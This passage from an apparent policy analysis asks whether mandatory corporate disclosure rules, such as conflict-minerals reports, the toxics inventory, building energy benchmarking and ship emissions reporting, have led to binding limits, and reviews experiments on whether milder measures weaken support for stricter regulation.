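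### The mining ban, the boycott and the reports

Most of this research measures the effect of everything that followed the law's passage in July 2010, including the Congolese mining ban. In 2011, two coalitions of electronics companies also announced that they had stopped buying from smelters that could not prove their minerals were unconnected to the conflict. Companies did not file their first reports until 2014.

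Parker and Vadheim's data end before any company had filed a report. In their 2014 draft, they treated the American law and the Congolese ban together as policies that could make violence worse. Their results are evidence about what happens when buyers and governments suddenly cut off a mining region, not when the public reads company reports.

The SEC raised a similar problem with a draft of GAO's 2024 report. According to GAO, the SEC said the draft blamed the SEC's rule for effects of the statute and drew causal conclusions that the statistics could not support. The SEC also said that GAO had left out studies with different conclusions and had not fully explained the limits of its data on violence.

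GAO replied that the statute had set out the main features of the rule, so people who reacted to the statute were in effect reacting to the rule. It argued that the boycott and the ban could both be seen as responses to the law, and so as part of its effect. It also cited a survey in which Congolese villagers recalled more conflict in 2010 and 2011 than the database had recorded, which suggests that the database undercounted violence after the law passed. GAO softened its language and now mostly describes the rule as "associated" with the spread of violence, though it kept "likely contributed" in one heading.

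GAO's answer is convincing about the boycott, since company representatives said they had begun preparing before the rule existed. It is less convincing about the ban, because the president had a reason of his own, though he may have acted partly in response to the American law. He announced the ban on a visit to North Kivu, where he reportedly said he was determined to deal with the violence of armed groups.

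The ban was probably too short to directly cause violence years later, but it could have had lasting effects if armed groups moved to gold areas during it and stayed there. M23 also captured the capital of North Kivu in 2012, which added to the violence in a province that these studies count among the most affected.

Baik and colleagues come closest to testing the reports themselves. In another part of their study, they linked the rule to less conflict in Congo and its neighbours taken together. GAO set this result aside because it doesn't separate Congo from the other countries and uses no data from before July 2010. Those are good reasons not to judge the whole law by it, but comparing the years just before and after the first filings is a sensible way to test whether reporting added anything once the law was in place. However, UN and Congolese forces had defeated M23 in 2013, so some places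 might have become calmer after 2014 without any reports.

Section 1502 therefore changed how companies behaved, and some of that change came before they had published anything. Many found it easiest to prepare for a report by avoiding minerals from the region. A company could then show a cleaner supply chain while Congolese miners lost their jobs and armed groups found other income.

### How the rule became weaker

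The statute lets the president end the reporting rule once armed groups no longer benefit from the trade in these minerals. They still benefit, but a court has struck down some important parts of the rule and the SEC's staff has stopped enforcing others.

The 2014 court ruling on free speech removed the requirement that companies report an unfavourable label to the SEC and post it on their own websites. That requirement was the part of the rule most like a restaurant's hygiene grade. SEC staff then told companies that they no longer had to label their products, and would need an independent audit of their tracing only if they chose to call a product "DRC conflict free".

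Companies had a reason not to use the favourable label, because they would then have to pay for an audit. None of the 100 companies in GAO's 2023 sample used it. Of all 1,017 companies that filed that year, seven submitted an audit, and 114 cited the SEC's guidance as their reason for not submitting one.

In 2017, SEC staff decided not to recommend enforcing the tracing requirement, and described the decision as temporary. It doesn't bind the SEC's commissioners, who could still take action against a company. In June 2024 the review of the rule was still on the agency's long-term agenda, so any change was probably at least a year away. The tracing requirement was still largely unenforced in 2026.

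In 2016 GAO recommended that the Commerce Department plan how to check the accuracy of the audits and set standards for them. A Commerce official said in 2018 that the department would not develop those standards while the SEC was revising its rule. By April 2024 the department had still not carried out the recommendation.

The number of companies filing conflict-minerals disclosures fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022, then rose by 12 in 2023. Mergers and companies leaving the stock market may explain some of the fall. People in the industry told GAO that some companies may also have stopped filing because they didn't expect a penalty. Others kept filing because they feared losing customers, so pressure from customers seems to have sustained some reporting after enforcement weakened. In 2023, 42 companies also voluntarily reported on cobalt, which the rule doesn't cover.

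The poor results in Congo are not a strong argument for a stricter rule. Supporters of a binding limit could argue that reporting failed because it was too weak, but opponents of regulation could use the same results to argue for repeal. When GAO published its findings, the law firm blog Cooley PubCo called them "devastating" and asked whether they would lead Congress to re-examine section 1502.

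### Europe's rule for importers

The European Union adopted its own conflict-minerals regulation in 2017, and it took effect in January 2021. It covers the same four minerals but applies to importers. It imposes a due-diligence duty, which legally requires companies to look for harms in their operations or suppliers and act on them, as well as to report.

The regulation uses a five-step standard from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. A company sets up a system for managing its suppliers, identifies the risks, responds to them, arranges independent audits of smelters, and reports every year. About 94 percent of the companies that traced their minerals under the American rule in 2023 said they had followed this standard. But the American rule lets a company go through the process, report that it could not find the source of its minerals, and keep buying.

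Europe's regulation came after the American one and requires more, as supporters of a disclosure-first sequence would predict. To pass Pahle and colleagues' test for policy sequences, however, the American rule must also have removed a barrier to the European one. It may have done so by getting companies used to questioning their suppliers and by creating demand for smelter audits, which would have made a duty on importers easier to carry out. But both laws draw on the OECD's standard, so their similarity alone doesn't show that one led to the other.

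If the American disclosure rule did help bring about a stricter law, that law was passed outside the United States. The US government had the companies' reports, officials who read them and years of GAO evaluations, but its own rule became weaker over the same period.

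## Whether binding limits have followed reporting rules

The order in which two laws passed is weak evidence that one led to the other, as Europe's duty on mineral importers shows. Other cases give better evidence of whether people used reported figures to argue for a limit or to write one.

### Toxic air pollution

In the United States, a strict law on toxic air pollution followed the first inventory figures within two years. Factories began sending in their reports in July 1988. On 22 March 1989 the National Wildlife Federation, a conservation group, published *Danger Downwind* (Poje, Dean and Burke, 1989), in which it demanded new legislation. The report used EPA's data to show that factories had released more than 100 million pounds each of ten chemicals into the air in 1987.

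Campaigners' most damaging comparison was between what factories released and what EPA regulated. In the 18 years since Congress passed the Clean Air Act, EPA had set national standards for only seven toxic air pollutants. Only one of them, benzene, was among the 25 chemicals factories released in the largest quantities. Before the inventory, campaigners could complain that EPA had regulated so few chemicals, but they could not say how much pollution was left unregulated.

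Politicians used the figures too. Henry Waxman, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for clean-air bills, released the air data to the press the same month. On 12 April, EPA (1989) announced that releases to the air totalled 2.7 billion pounds nationwide. President George H. W. Bush proposed a new clean-air law in June and signed the Clean Air Act Amendments on 15 November 1990.

In the amendments, Congress itself listed 189 toxic air pollutants and told EPA to set standards for the industries that emitted them. For most existing plants, the standard must be at least as strict as the average emission rate of the cleanest 12 percent of plants in the industry.

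Much of this matched what the National Wildlife Federation had asked for, including a list of pollutants, standards based on the best technology, operating permits and an independent board to investigate chemical accidents. The group had also wanted small sources such as dry cleaners to cut every pollutant by 90 percent within ten years, but it did not get this.

The text of the law also reflects the inventory. Plants that cut their toxic emissions by 90 percent ahead of schedule could get six more years to meet the new standards. They generally had to measure the cut from a base year no earlier than 1987, the first year the inventory covered. But EPA could not derive the main standards from the inventory, because a factory's yearly total does not show how well its equipment controls pollution. The figures were therefore more useful for arguing that limits were needed than for setting them.

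Several other things favoured a clean-air law at the time. Congress had argued about acid rain and smog for most of the 1980s, and the Bhopal disaster had already led to proposals on toxic air pollution. Bush had promised in his campaign to be an environmental president. In January 1989 George Mitchell, who wanted a stricter law, had replaced Robert Byrd of coal-producing West Virginia as Senate majority leader. The tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska two days after the National Wildlife Federation published its report.

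Ignorance was one barrier to regulation, and the old law was another. It required EPA to protect health with an "ample margin of safety". For a chemical that might cause cancer at any dose, this could have meant closing whole industries, so EPA was reluctant to regulate at all. Congress removed that barrier by basing the first round of standards on available technology. Without the inventory, Congress would probably still have passed a clean-air law in 1990, but perhaps with a weaker section on toxic pollution.

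The inventory also led to measures that stopped short of limits. The Pollution Prevention Act, which Congress also passed in 1990, made factories report what they were doing to recycle waste or avoid creating it. Grayson (1992), in *The Pollution Prevention Act of 1990*, describes the inventory's data as instrumental in attempts to get industry to use and waste fewer toxic chemicals, such as EPA's voluntary programme for 17 of them. The Massachusetts law of 1989 went further by making factories plan how to use less of their toxic chemicals, but it did not make them carry out the plans.

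### Energy use in buildings

Enough American cities have passed laws requiring buildings to report their energy use that it is possible to count how many of these laws led to a limit, which is rare in this field. Under these "benchmarking laws", owners of large buildings enter their floor area and energy bills into a free EPA tool, which calculates the building's energy use per square foot. Some cities have since added a building performance standard, which caps a building's energy use or emissions and usually becomes stricter over time.

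Washington, D.C. passed the first benchmarking law in 2008 and the first performance standard in 2018. New York passed a benchmarking law in 2009 and a cap on emissions in 2019. Boston passed its reporting law in 2013 and added a cap in 2021.

Mayor Michael Bloomberg's 2009 plan for New York combined a reporting law with a requirement that owners of large buildings carry out energy-saving work. He dropped the work requirement when owners objected to the cost during a recession, but kept the reporting law. In 2014 his successor, Bill de Blasio, promised to cut the city's emissions by 80 percent by 2050 and warned owners that mandatory measures would follow if voluntary cuts fell short. Climate groups then campaigned for a cap on buildings' emissions, which the property industry opposed, and the city council passed one in 2019. Owners who exceed it face a penalty of up to $268 for each extra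 tonne of carbon dioxide.

The reported data helped cities write these limits. In *The Implementation of Local Building Performance Standards*, Billy, Kontokosta and colleagues (2026) describe the limits as largely the next regulatory step after benchmarking. A hospital needs more energy than a block of flats of the same size, so a city needs figures for each type of building before it can set a reasonable limit. In Boston, an office building may emit up to 5.3 kilograms of greenhouse gas per square foot a year from 2025 to 2029, 3.2 kilograms from 2030 to 2034, and nothing in 2050.

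The cities also found that the published data were not always accurate enough for enforcing limits, because owners had left gaps and made mistakes in their reports. A wrong floor area matters little when it only affects a figure on a city website, but it can cost an owner a lot of money when the limit depends on it. Cities had to correct these problems while setting up the new programmes, most with fewer than about a dozen staff.

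By November 2024, nine local governments had performance standards, and eight of them had passed a benchmarking law first. The ninth, Chula Vista in California, adopted both in one ordinance in 2021, after the state had introduced its own reporting law. If we look only at governments that adopted limits, reporting seems to lead to limits almost every time.

The result is very different when the count starts from the reporting laws. Burton (2026), in *2026 Building Policies Outlook*, counted 16 active performance standards among states and local governments, and nearly 60 governments with benchmarking laws, a share of about 27 percent. Two of the 16, Chula Vista and West Hollywood, adopted reporting and a cap together. Without them, the share is about 23 percent.

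This rate will probably rise, because some of the reporting laws are new. New Orleans and Clayton, Missouri, joined the list only in 2025, while Washington and New York took ten years to move from reporting to a cap. Burton listed several governments that might adopt a standard in 2026 or 2027, including Columbus, Los Angeles and Santa Monica. But some early adopters have not moved beyond reporting. Chicago and Philadelphia have required reporting for more than a decade, but neither was among the nine governments that had a standard in November 2024. Both appear on the membership map in the National BPS Coalition's *The State of Building Performance Standards (BPS) in the U.S* (2026), which covers governments that have passed a standard or promised one.

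The rate also doesn't show how much reporting contributed. Cities with strong support for climate action are more likely to pass both kinds of law, and a city planning a cap would have to collect the data anyway. The Institute for Market Transformation (IMT), where Burton works, campaigns for these standards, so part of the pattern may come from campaigners who always intended to ask for both. A fair test would compare cities with equal support for climate policy, only some of which had started with reporting.

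These caps are also still fairly gentle. In three of the four cities Billy and colleagues studied in detail, more than 60 percent of properties met the first target before it took effect. Many cities have postponed deadlines or let owners comply in other ways, such as paying into a fund. In March 2026 Billy and colleagues knew of no local government that had penalised a building for missing its target. IMT is more optimistic. Its *What's Happening with Building Performance Standards* reports that New York received 93 percent of the reports due under its cap, that more than 95 percent of the private-building reports it audited were compliant, and that cities are following through on penalties. High compliance is good news for the law's survival, but it doesn't yet show that the cap has forced many owners to do more than they would have done without it.

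Burton warns that the Energy Choice Act, a U.S. House bill meant to stop states and cities from banning gas appliances, could also stop them from adopting or enforcing performance standards.

### Carbon emissions from ships

The European Union and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, began with similar reporting rules but got very different results. The EU required ships above 5,000 gross tonnes to report their emissions from 2018, and the IMO required ships of about the same size to report their fuel use from 2019. Both presented reporting as the first of three steps. In 2013 the European Commission planned to collect emissions data, then set targets, and then introduce a price or another market measure. The IMO planned to collect data, analyse them, and then decide whether to do more.

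The EU has gone as far as putting a price on shipping emissions. In January 2024 it brought shipping into its carbon market, where companies must hand over one allowance for each tonne they emit. The market counts all emissions on voyages between EU ports and half of those on voyages between the EU and elsewhere. Companies had to cover 40 percent of these emissions for 2024 and 70 percent for 2025, and must cover all of them from 2026. The owner of a ship that emits 10,000 tonnes a year sailing between Rotterdam and Singapore would therefore owe 2,000 allowances for 2024 and 5,000 for 2026. An owner who hands over too few must pay at least €100 for each missing tonne and still supply the allowances, and the EU can eventually ban that owner's ships from European ports.

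A company's independently verified emissions reports determine how many allowances it owes, which links the reporting rule very directly to the limit. The Commission also said at the start what the reports were for, so it did not come up with this explanation afterwards.

The IMO seemed to be close to setting a price on emissions as well. In April 2025 its members approved a draft Net-Zero Framework, which would limit the greenhouse gases that a ship's fuel emits per unit of energy and charge ships that exceeded the limit. The money would go into a fund, partly to help developing countries move to cleaner shipping. Members were due to adopt the framework formally that October. ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026) reports that the United States threatened countries supporting the fee with sanctions and visa restrictions. Members then voted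 by 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year, according to Lamart, Nicholls and Campbell. IMO (2025) said that members would use the time to "work towards consensus".

Negotiators at the UN shipping talks put off a decision on binding limits again in December 2026, and they may end up with a weaker plan. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the closing session approved a compromise text as a basis for further talks in April. The original framework had two levels of limit, and the charge depended on which of them a ship missed. The new text starts with a single limit that would later split into two, but it doesn't specify the limit's level or the date of the split. It would also let companies invest in projects to clean up shipping instead of paying into a fund. If those investments made a profit, a company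 could gain financially from missing its target. Ships would not have to comply before 2030.

The IMO's members had information about fuel use but disagreed about whether ships should pay for their emissions. The Straits Times' *UN shipping agency talks end without carbon price deal* reports that the United States and Saudi Arabia, two of the largest oil producers, strongly opposed any compulsory carbon price, while the EU and some Pacific states supported one. The International Chamber of Shipping, a major industry body, was disappointed that the talks ended without a deal because its members wanted to know which fuels to invest in.

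The EU had advantages unrelated to reporting. It already ran a carbon market and could use the same officials, accounts and penalties for ships. A few reluctant governments could not block the law, and member states would receive most of the money from selling allowances. The IMO, by contrast, has to persuade governments that can threaten one another, and it relies on them to enforce its rules.

The EU publishes each ship's emissions under the ship's name, while the IMO keeps ships anonymous in the data it shares. Strictly speaking, only the EU's scheme demands disclosure, so public pressure may have been weaker under the IMO's. But naming individual ships would probably not have changed the positions of the American and Saudi governments.

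The IMO has also set limits without first requiring fuel reports. In 2011 it adopted efficiency standards for the design of new ships, five years before it agreed to collect those reports. The standards were easier to agree on because they added no charge for ships already in service.

### Forced labour and other abuses in supply chains

Britain's Modern Slavery Act of 2015 requires companies that do business in the UK and have a turnover of at least £36 million to publish a statement every year. The statement must describe what the company has done to make sure its business and supply chains are free of slavery and human trafficking. A company can also comply by stating that it has done nothing.

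Campaigners and some large companies had pressed for this section of the Act, and many campaigners hoped to strengthen it later. In 2019 an independent review for the government estimated that about 40 percent of the companies covered were not complying at all. In 2020 the government promised to make certain topics compulsory in companies' statements, but it did not pass the necessary law. In July 2025, ten years after the Act, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights was still calling for a legal duty to prevent abuses.

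In March 2017 France adopted a law requiring its largest companies to draw up and carry out a plan to identify and prevent serious harm to people and the environment in their own operations, their subsidiaries and their regular suppliers. Campaigners and unions can take a company to court if it fails to do so, and victims can claim damages. The first judgment on the substance of a case under the law came in December 2023, when a Paris court ordered La Poste, the French postal company, to improve its plan.

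British statements could not have led to the French law, because French legislators introduced their first bill in 2013, before the British Act existed. A French law of 2001 had already made listed companies report on their social and environmental effects. But the campaign relied mainly on a disaster and a gap in the law, which campaigners could point to without using company reports. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, many of them making clothes for Western brands, and it was very hard to hold those brands legally responsible.

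The French duty then became a model for other countries. Germany passed its own supply-chain law in 2021, and in 2024 the EU adopted a directive that would place a due-diligence duty on large companies. The EU had already passed a reporting law for large companies in 2014, and the Commission argued that voluntary action had not been enough. The reports may have helped it show this, but it also had national limits to build on, and companies that operated in several countries had a reason to prefer one European rule.

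The EU cut back the directive before any company had to follow it. As adopted, it covered companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million. In December 2025 the European Parliament and member states agreed to raise these thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion and to delay compliance until July 2029. They also removed the requirement for a climate transition plan and the EU-wide rules on companies' liability for damages. Supporters of the changes said European companies faced too many rules to compete with companies elsewhere.

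### Reporting rules in retreat

Reporting rules can be cut back too. EPA has proposed ending most of the programme in which Tomar found that facilities' emissions fell. The September 2025 proposal would permanently end reporting for 46 categories of source, according to EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026). Parts of the oil and gas industry would stay in the programme but would not have to report again until 2034.

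The proposal is not yet final, so more than 8,000 facilities remain in a programme that is barely operating. EPA moved the deadline for reporting 2025 emissions from March to October 2026, and then to March 2027. According to National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* (2026), EPA said that it needed time to read more than 50,000 comments and could not get its electronic reporting system ready. On 22 October, two environmental groups sued over the second delay. In *EPA Further Moves to Bury Climate Pollution Data*, the environmental group NRDC complained about the first delay, saying that EPA had not even opened the system to companies willing to report. NRDC also noted that Congress had ordered the programme in laws of 2008 and 2009, so a mandate from Congress has not protected it.

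Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* (2026) describes comments in which some companies that report their emissions asked EPA to keep all or part of the reporting programme. These companies use it to comply with foreign rules and to show customers that American products have a low carbon intensity. A reporting scheme can evidently win support from the companies it covers, but these companies were not asking for a limit on their emissions.

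The limits that might have followed the programme have not lasted either. In June 2009, a few months before EPA issued the reporting rule, the House of Representatives passed a cap-and-trade bill, which the Senate never voted on. EPA then tried to limit power plants' emissions under the existing Clean Air Act. National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026) recounts the decade of rewriting that followed:

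| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2015 | The Obama administration issued a plan that relied on producing more electricity from cleaner sources |
| 2019 | The first Trump administration replaced it with a rule limited to measures at individual plants |
| 2022 | The Supreme Court held that EPA could not base limits on a shift to cleaner sources |
| 2024 | The Biden administration issued new limits, based partly on capturing carbon dioxide and storing it |
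| 2026 | The second Trump administration repealed most of the 2024 limits |

Some standards for new plants remain, but EPA (2026) has proposed to repeal those as well. Existing coal plants have never had to meet a national limit on carbon emissions, though the government has published their emissions figures for decades. EPA based the 2026 repeal mainly on the cost and feasibility of the technology. More emissions data would not have settled that argument or the earlier one about the agency's legal powers.

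The SEC suspended its climate disclosure rule in April 2024, a month after adopting it, because of lawsuits. No company had to file a report under the rule before the agency proposed to rescind it, so there was no chance to see whether it would lead to binding limits.

An EU law of 2022 would have required about 50,000 companies to publish detailed sustainability reports. The agreement of December 2025 that weakened a binding limit, the supply-chain duty, also restricted this disclosure rule to companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million, which excluded most of those originally covered. People who support disclosure because it is less controversial than a limit therefore can't assume that it will survive when support for the limit fails.

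Several American states, by contrast, are expanding their own greenhouse-gas reporting. Some of the data will therefore still be collected, but a company with plants in several states may have to report differently to each. The figures could then be harder to combine into the national total that a future Congress would need.

### What helped reporting lead to a limit

Some features are more common in the sequences that reached a limit than in those that did not:

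| Reporting rule | Next step announced? | What companies report | Who could set a limit? | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US toxics inventory | No | Pounds of each chemical | Congress | Air-toxics law in 1990 |
| New York buildings | In 2014, as a warning | Energy use, convertible to emissions | The city council | Cap passed in 2019 |
| EU shipping | Yes | Tonnes of greenhouse gas | The EU | Carbon price from 2024 |
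| IMO shipping | Yes | Fuel use | Member states, by wide agreement | No carbon price |
| US greenhouse-gas programme | Not in the rule itself | Tonnes of greenhouse gas | Congress, or EPA with disputed powers | Most power-plant limits repealed |
| UK modern slavery statements | No | Written statements | Parliament | No duty to prevent abuses |

Announcing the next step probably helps, because companies know to prepare and campaigners can hold the government to its promise. But the IMO also announced a next step, and Congress passed the air-toxics law without announcing one beforehand. An announcement is more useful when the law also sets a date for the next decision and specifies who must make it.

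Regulators can also set limits or charges on a quantity that everyone measures in the same way. A city can cap kilograms of carbon dioxide per square foot, and the EU can charge by the tonne, but a modern slavery statement contains no such quantity. France dealt with this problem by requiring companies to take action. Courts then have to decide whether a company has done enough, which is harder than comparing its emissions with a limit.

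The most consistent difference between the cases where binding limits followed reporting rules and those where they did not is whether someone had clear authority to impose the limits. New York's council and the EU both did. EPA had carbon dioxide emissions data for every large power plant, but it spent years in court over what it could do about those emissions. The IMO's members had the power to act together but did not agree to use it. Disclosure can show a regulator where a problem is, but it cannot give the regulator legal powers or make its opponents change their minds.

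A limit also needs supporters who gain from it and are organised enough to fight for it. Conservation groups and people living near factories wanted the air-toxics law. European governments receive money from shipping allowances, and contractors get work when owners have to improve their buildings. Tuvalu and other Pacific islands would benefit greatly from lower shipping emissions but have far less influence than the United States. Forced workers abroad would benefit from a British duty to prevent abuses, but can't vote in Britain.

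The comparison covers only six cases, and several of the features tend to occur together, so it cannot show which feature matters most. Reasons for success are also easy to find once the result is known. If the IMO had adopted its carbon price in 2025, its early three-step plan would now look like an important cause.

Successful sequences are also easier to find than unsuccessful ones. A historian of the 1990 air law will come across the toxics inventory, but historians have little reason to write about a reporting law that nobody built on. The count of 133 federal disclosure policies between 1996 and 2005 does not show how many led to a limit. Burton's count of building laws avoids this problem because it includes cities that went no further than reporting. But a rate of about one in four may be too optimistic for other fields, because cities usually have clear authority over buildings,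 energy companies already meter the buildings' energy use, and an organised group has campaigned for the caps.

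## Whether disclosure weakens the demand for limits

A reporting law might make a binding limit less likely through displacement, in which a milder measure weakens support for a binding rule. Companies might cause this on purpose by improving just enough that a campaign for a law no longer seems worth the trouble. It might also happen unintentionally, if voters and officials feel that someone has already dealt with the problem.

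### Improving just enough to avoid a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled how companies can deliberately weaken the demand for a law. Citizens in the model want less pollution, but getting a law takes time and money because they have to learn about the issue, organise and lobby. Companies first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily, and citizens then decide whether a campaign is still worthwhile. Companies can therefore prevent a law by cutting enough that the extra cuts a law would bring are worth less to citizens than the time and money a campaign would take.

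Suppose a law would force a factory to cut its emissions by 100 tonnes a year. The factory's neighbours value each tonne at $10,000, so the law is worth $1 million to them, and a campaign that is certain to win it would cost $400,000. If the factory does nothing, they campaign and end up $600,000 better off. If the factory cuts 60 tonnes on its own, a law would add only 40 tonnes, worth $400,000. That equals the cost of the campaign, so the neighbours have no reason to start one.

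The neighbours are no worse off, because they get 60 tonnes of cuts, worth $600,000, without paying for a campaign, and the law would have left them with the same amount after campaign costs. The factory gains because it avoids cutting the other 40 tonnes. As long as citizens judge their own interests correctly, companies can only keep them out of politics by leaving them at least as well off as a campaign would.

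The wider public can still lose. Suppose a town downwind would also have benefited from the law but would not have helped to pay for the campaign. It gets 60 tonnes of cuts instead of 100 and saves no campaign costs. The neighbours can also lose if the factory exaggerates its cuts, or reverses them once potential campaigners have moved on.

A weak campaign also leads the factory to make a smaller voluntary cut. If the neighbours had an even chance of winning, the factory would need to cut only 20 tonnes, because an even chance of eliminating the remaining 80 is worth $400,000. Without the voluntary cut, the campaign would have won a cut of 50 tonnes on average.

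Disclosure changes this bargain by making campaigns cheaper. If published figures reduced the neighbours' research enough to lower the cost of a campaign from $400,000 to $250,000, the factory would have to cut 75 tonnes to keep them from campaigning. Published figures would also make it harder to exaggerate. In the model, disclosure could therefore reduce pollution without making a law more likely, because the company responds to the stronger threat by doing more of what the law would have required.

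Maxwell and colleagues tested the model on toxic releases in US states. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, since citizens who already belong to a group can organise more easily. As the model predicts, the researchers found that companies reduced their toxic releases when this threat grew. Kraft, Abel and Stephan's study of the same inventory of toxic releases also linked conservation groups to falling pollution.

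This is evidence that companies respond to the threat of a law, but members of conservation groups could also have lowered releases by complaining to plants directly or pressing officials to enforce existing permits. Lower releases don't show that citizens then stopped asking for laws, either. Congress passed strict limits on toxic air pollution in 1990, so if companies had hoped to prevent those limits with voluntary cuts, they failed.

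In a later model, *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad add boycotts and let the contest run over time. They find that self-regulation saves the government administrative costs but causes delay. Activists gain when no regulator is active, because companies improve to prevent or end a boycott. When a regulator is active, companies improve to keep it from acting, and activists do worse.

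*Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) models a government that offers companies modest technical help and good publicity for reaching environmental goals. Earlier models treated such agreements as a cheap way to avoid regulation that would otherwise have followed. In Lyon's model, governments may instead use these weak tools when political opposition has already made a tax impossible, in which case the agreement does not displace any regulation.

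### Experiments in which mild measures reduced support

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments to test how voters, activists and government officials reacted when companies adopted voluntary environmental programmes. Even fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules.

The result for activists and officials is the more worrying one for a strategy that starts with disclosure, because they would have to keep pushing for limits after winning disclosure. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined the voluntary programme. This makes sense, because a law is still clearly useful when some companies stay out.

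Three behavioural scientists tested a mild government policy instead, in six experiments with about 4,400 participants in all. The mild policy would enrol households in a renewable-electricity plan unless they opted out. The strict one was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. In some experiments, half of the participants could choose only the tax or nothing, while the rest could also choose the electricity plan, alone or together with the tax. In others, everyone decided on both policies, but in a different order. These were the results for the carbon tax:

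| People compared | Support when the tax was the only option or came first | Support when the electricity plan was also an option or came first |
|---|---|---|
| 201 recruited online | 70% | 55% |
| 401 recruited online | 72% | 63% |
| 399 recruited online, told more about the tax's costs | 46% | 38% |
| 402 recruited online, told more about the tax's costs | 45% | 26% |
| 409 recruited online | 61% | 43% |
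| 321 graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |
| 379 recruited online | 70% | 60% |

Support was lower in every comparison, although three of the smaller drops (72 to 63, 46 to 38 and 70 to 60 percent) could be due to chance. Even the policy graduates showed the effect, despite their training, and more than half of those who took part had held jobs in which they influenced public policy.

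The researchers found evidence against the explanation that people simply dislike adopting two policies at once. When they replaced the electricity plan with a plan to enrol workers in a pension, support for the carbon tax stayed at 44 percent. The effect also ran in only one direction, since people who had already decided on the tax supported the electricity plan as much as everyone else did, at about 86 percent.

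The researchers then found two ways to remove the effect. They told some participants that the electricity plan would do little about total emissions, and support for the tax rose from 60 to 72 percent. They told others that the government could use the money from the carbon tax to lower other taxes, and support rose to 73 percent. Neither message significantly changed support for the electricity plan. Participants seem to have turned away from the tax because they hoped that a painless policy would be enough, and telling them how little it would do was sufficient to correct this.

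People's own efforts can have a similar effect. Seth Werfel's *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017) describes survey experiments with more than 14,000 people in Japan, where the government had asked households to save electricity after the Fukushima nuclear accident. Participants who first had to report their own energy-saving actions were less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions. Werfel argues that thinking about these actions made people feel the country had made enough progress.

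Landcare Research's *Crowding out* describes a similar result among 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand. Some of them first read that individual action to save energy and reduce waste was important for the climate. They then supported climate policy for farming less than those who had read nothing. The message was less likely to reduce support for policies on biodiversity, a subject it did not mention.

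### Experiments that found no displacement

These experiments all asked people for opinions, mostly about policies that nobody was about to adopt. In *Is Sustainable Finance a Dangerous Placebo?*, Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues (2023) tested the same worry with real money shortly before a real vote. In June 2023 Switzerland held a referendum on a law to reach net-zero greenhouse-gas emissions by 2050. During the campaign, the researchers asked a representative sample of 2,051 Swiss people to put 1,000 francs into one of two investment funds. They carried out the choices of ten randomly selected participants, who would receive the value of the investment a year later.

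Half of the participants saw only ordinary financial information. The others also learned that one of the two funds was a climate fund and how both performed on climate. With this information, 76 percent chose the climate fund, compared with 30 percent without it. Everyone then read the arguments for and against the law and could donate part of any payout to either campaign.

Heeb and colleagues found no evidence that green investing displaced support for regulation. People who had knowingly chosen between a climate fund and an ordinary one gave an average of 35.1 francs to the campaign for the law, after subtracting donations to the other side, compared with 31.2 francs in the comparison group. The difference was too small to rule out chance. The result was similar for how people intended to vote, and there was no effect among swing voters.

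The researchers later repeated the experiment in the United Kingdom, using a parliamentary campaign on climate instead of a referendum. The published version, *Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026), concludes that the estimates rule out displacement and suggest a small increase in political support for green policy. According to the University of St. Gallen's *Does green investing reduce political support for green policy?* (2026), this increase appeared when the researchers combined the data from the two countries.

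Several differences could explain why these results conflict with those for the carbon tax. A climate fund is a private product that few people would mistake for a national climate policy, whereas a default electricity plan and a carbon tax look like alternative solutions to the same problem. Swiss participants also read the case for the law just before they donated. This may have reminded them how much remained to be done, like the message about the electricity plan's small effect. Real campaigns also provide such reminders, so experiments without them may exaggerate displacement.

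Who pays for a policy may also matter. *Moderating spillover*, a response to the work on household behaviour, found that thinking about one's own green behaviour rarely reduced support for climate policy and could increase it. One condition for reduced support was that the policy's costs appeared to fall on individuals and not on industry. A carbon tax that raises heating bills meets that condition much better than a limit on what companies may do.

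Voluntary action by companies can also increase support for binding limits. In a pair of experiments published in 2019, learning that companies had announced a change in their practices could make participants more willing to support a law requiring it, depending on their political views. A company that changes its behaviour may reassure people that the problem is under control, but it also shows that the problem is real and the remedy is affordable.

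### What the experiments imply for reporting laws

These experiments tested voluntary company programmes, an electricity plan, household habits and an investment fund, all of which are supposed to reduce harm directly. None tested a disclosure law, which people may find less reassuring because it only requires companies to report. Such a law also produces a steady supply of figures, some alarming enough for campaigners to use, as the National Wildlife Federation did in 1989.

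A disclosure law could still reassure people who never read the reports. They might hear that companies now have to publish their risks and assume that somebody checks the reports and acts on them. The effect on public demand for limits would then depend more on the law's reputation than on its content. Dull reports would weaken that demand more than shocking ones, because nothing in them would lead people to question the assumption.

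Researchers could test this fairly easily by telling a random half of a sample that companies must publish certain information, without showing them any of it, and then asking everyone whether they support a limit. A further group could read an actual report before answering. Comparing the groups would separate the effect of having a disclosure law from the effect of what companies disclose. The study should include legislators and campaigners, because a ten-point drop in public support may not matter if the people who write and promote laws stay committed to a limit.

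Campaigners can try to reduce the risk in the meantime. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, advises people who promote small green actions to present them as steps towards a larger goal. Together with the carbon-tax results, this suggests that campaigners should say openly that a reporting law will not control the harm by itself. But a legislator who wants credit for solving the problem, or a company that wants no further rules, has an incentive to describe the same law as a solution.

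### When it pays to ask for disclosure first

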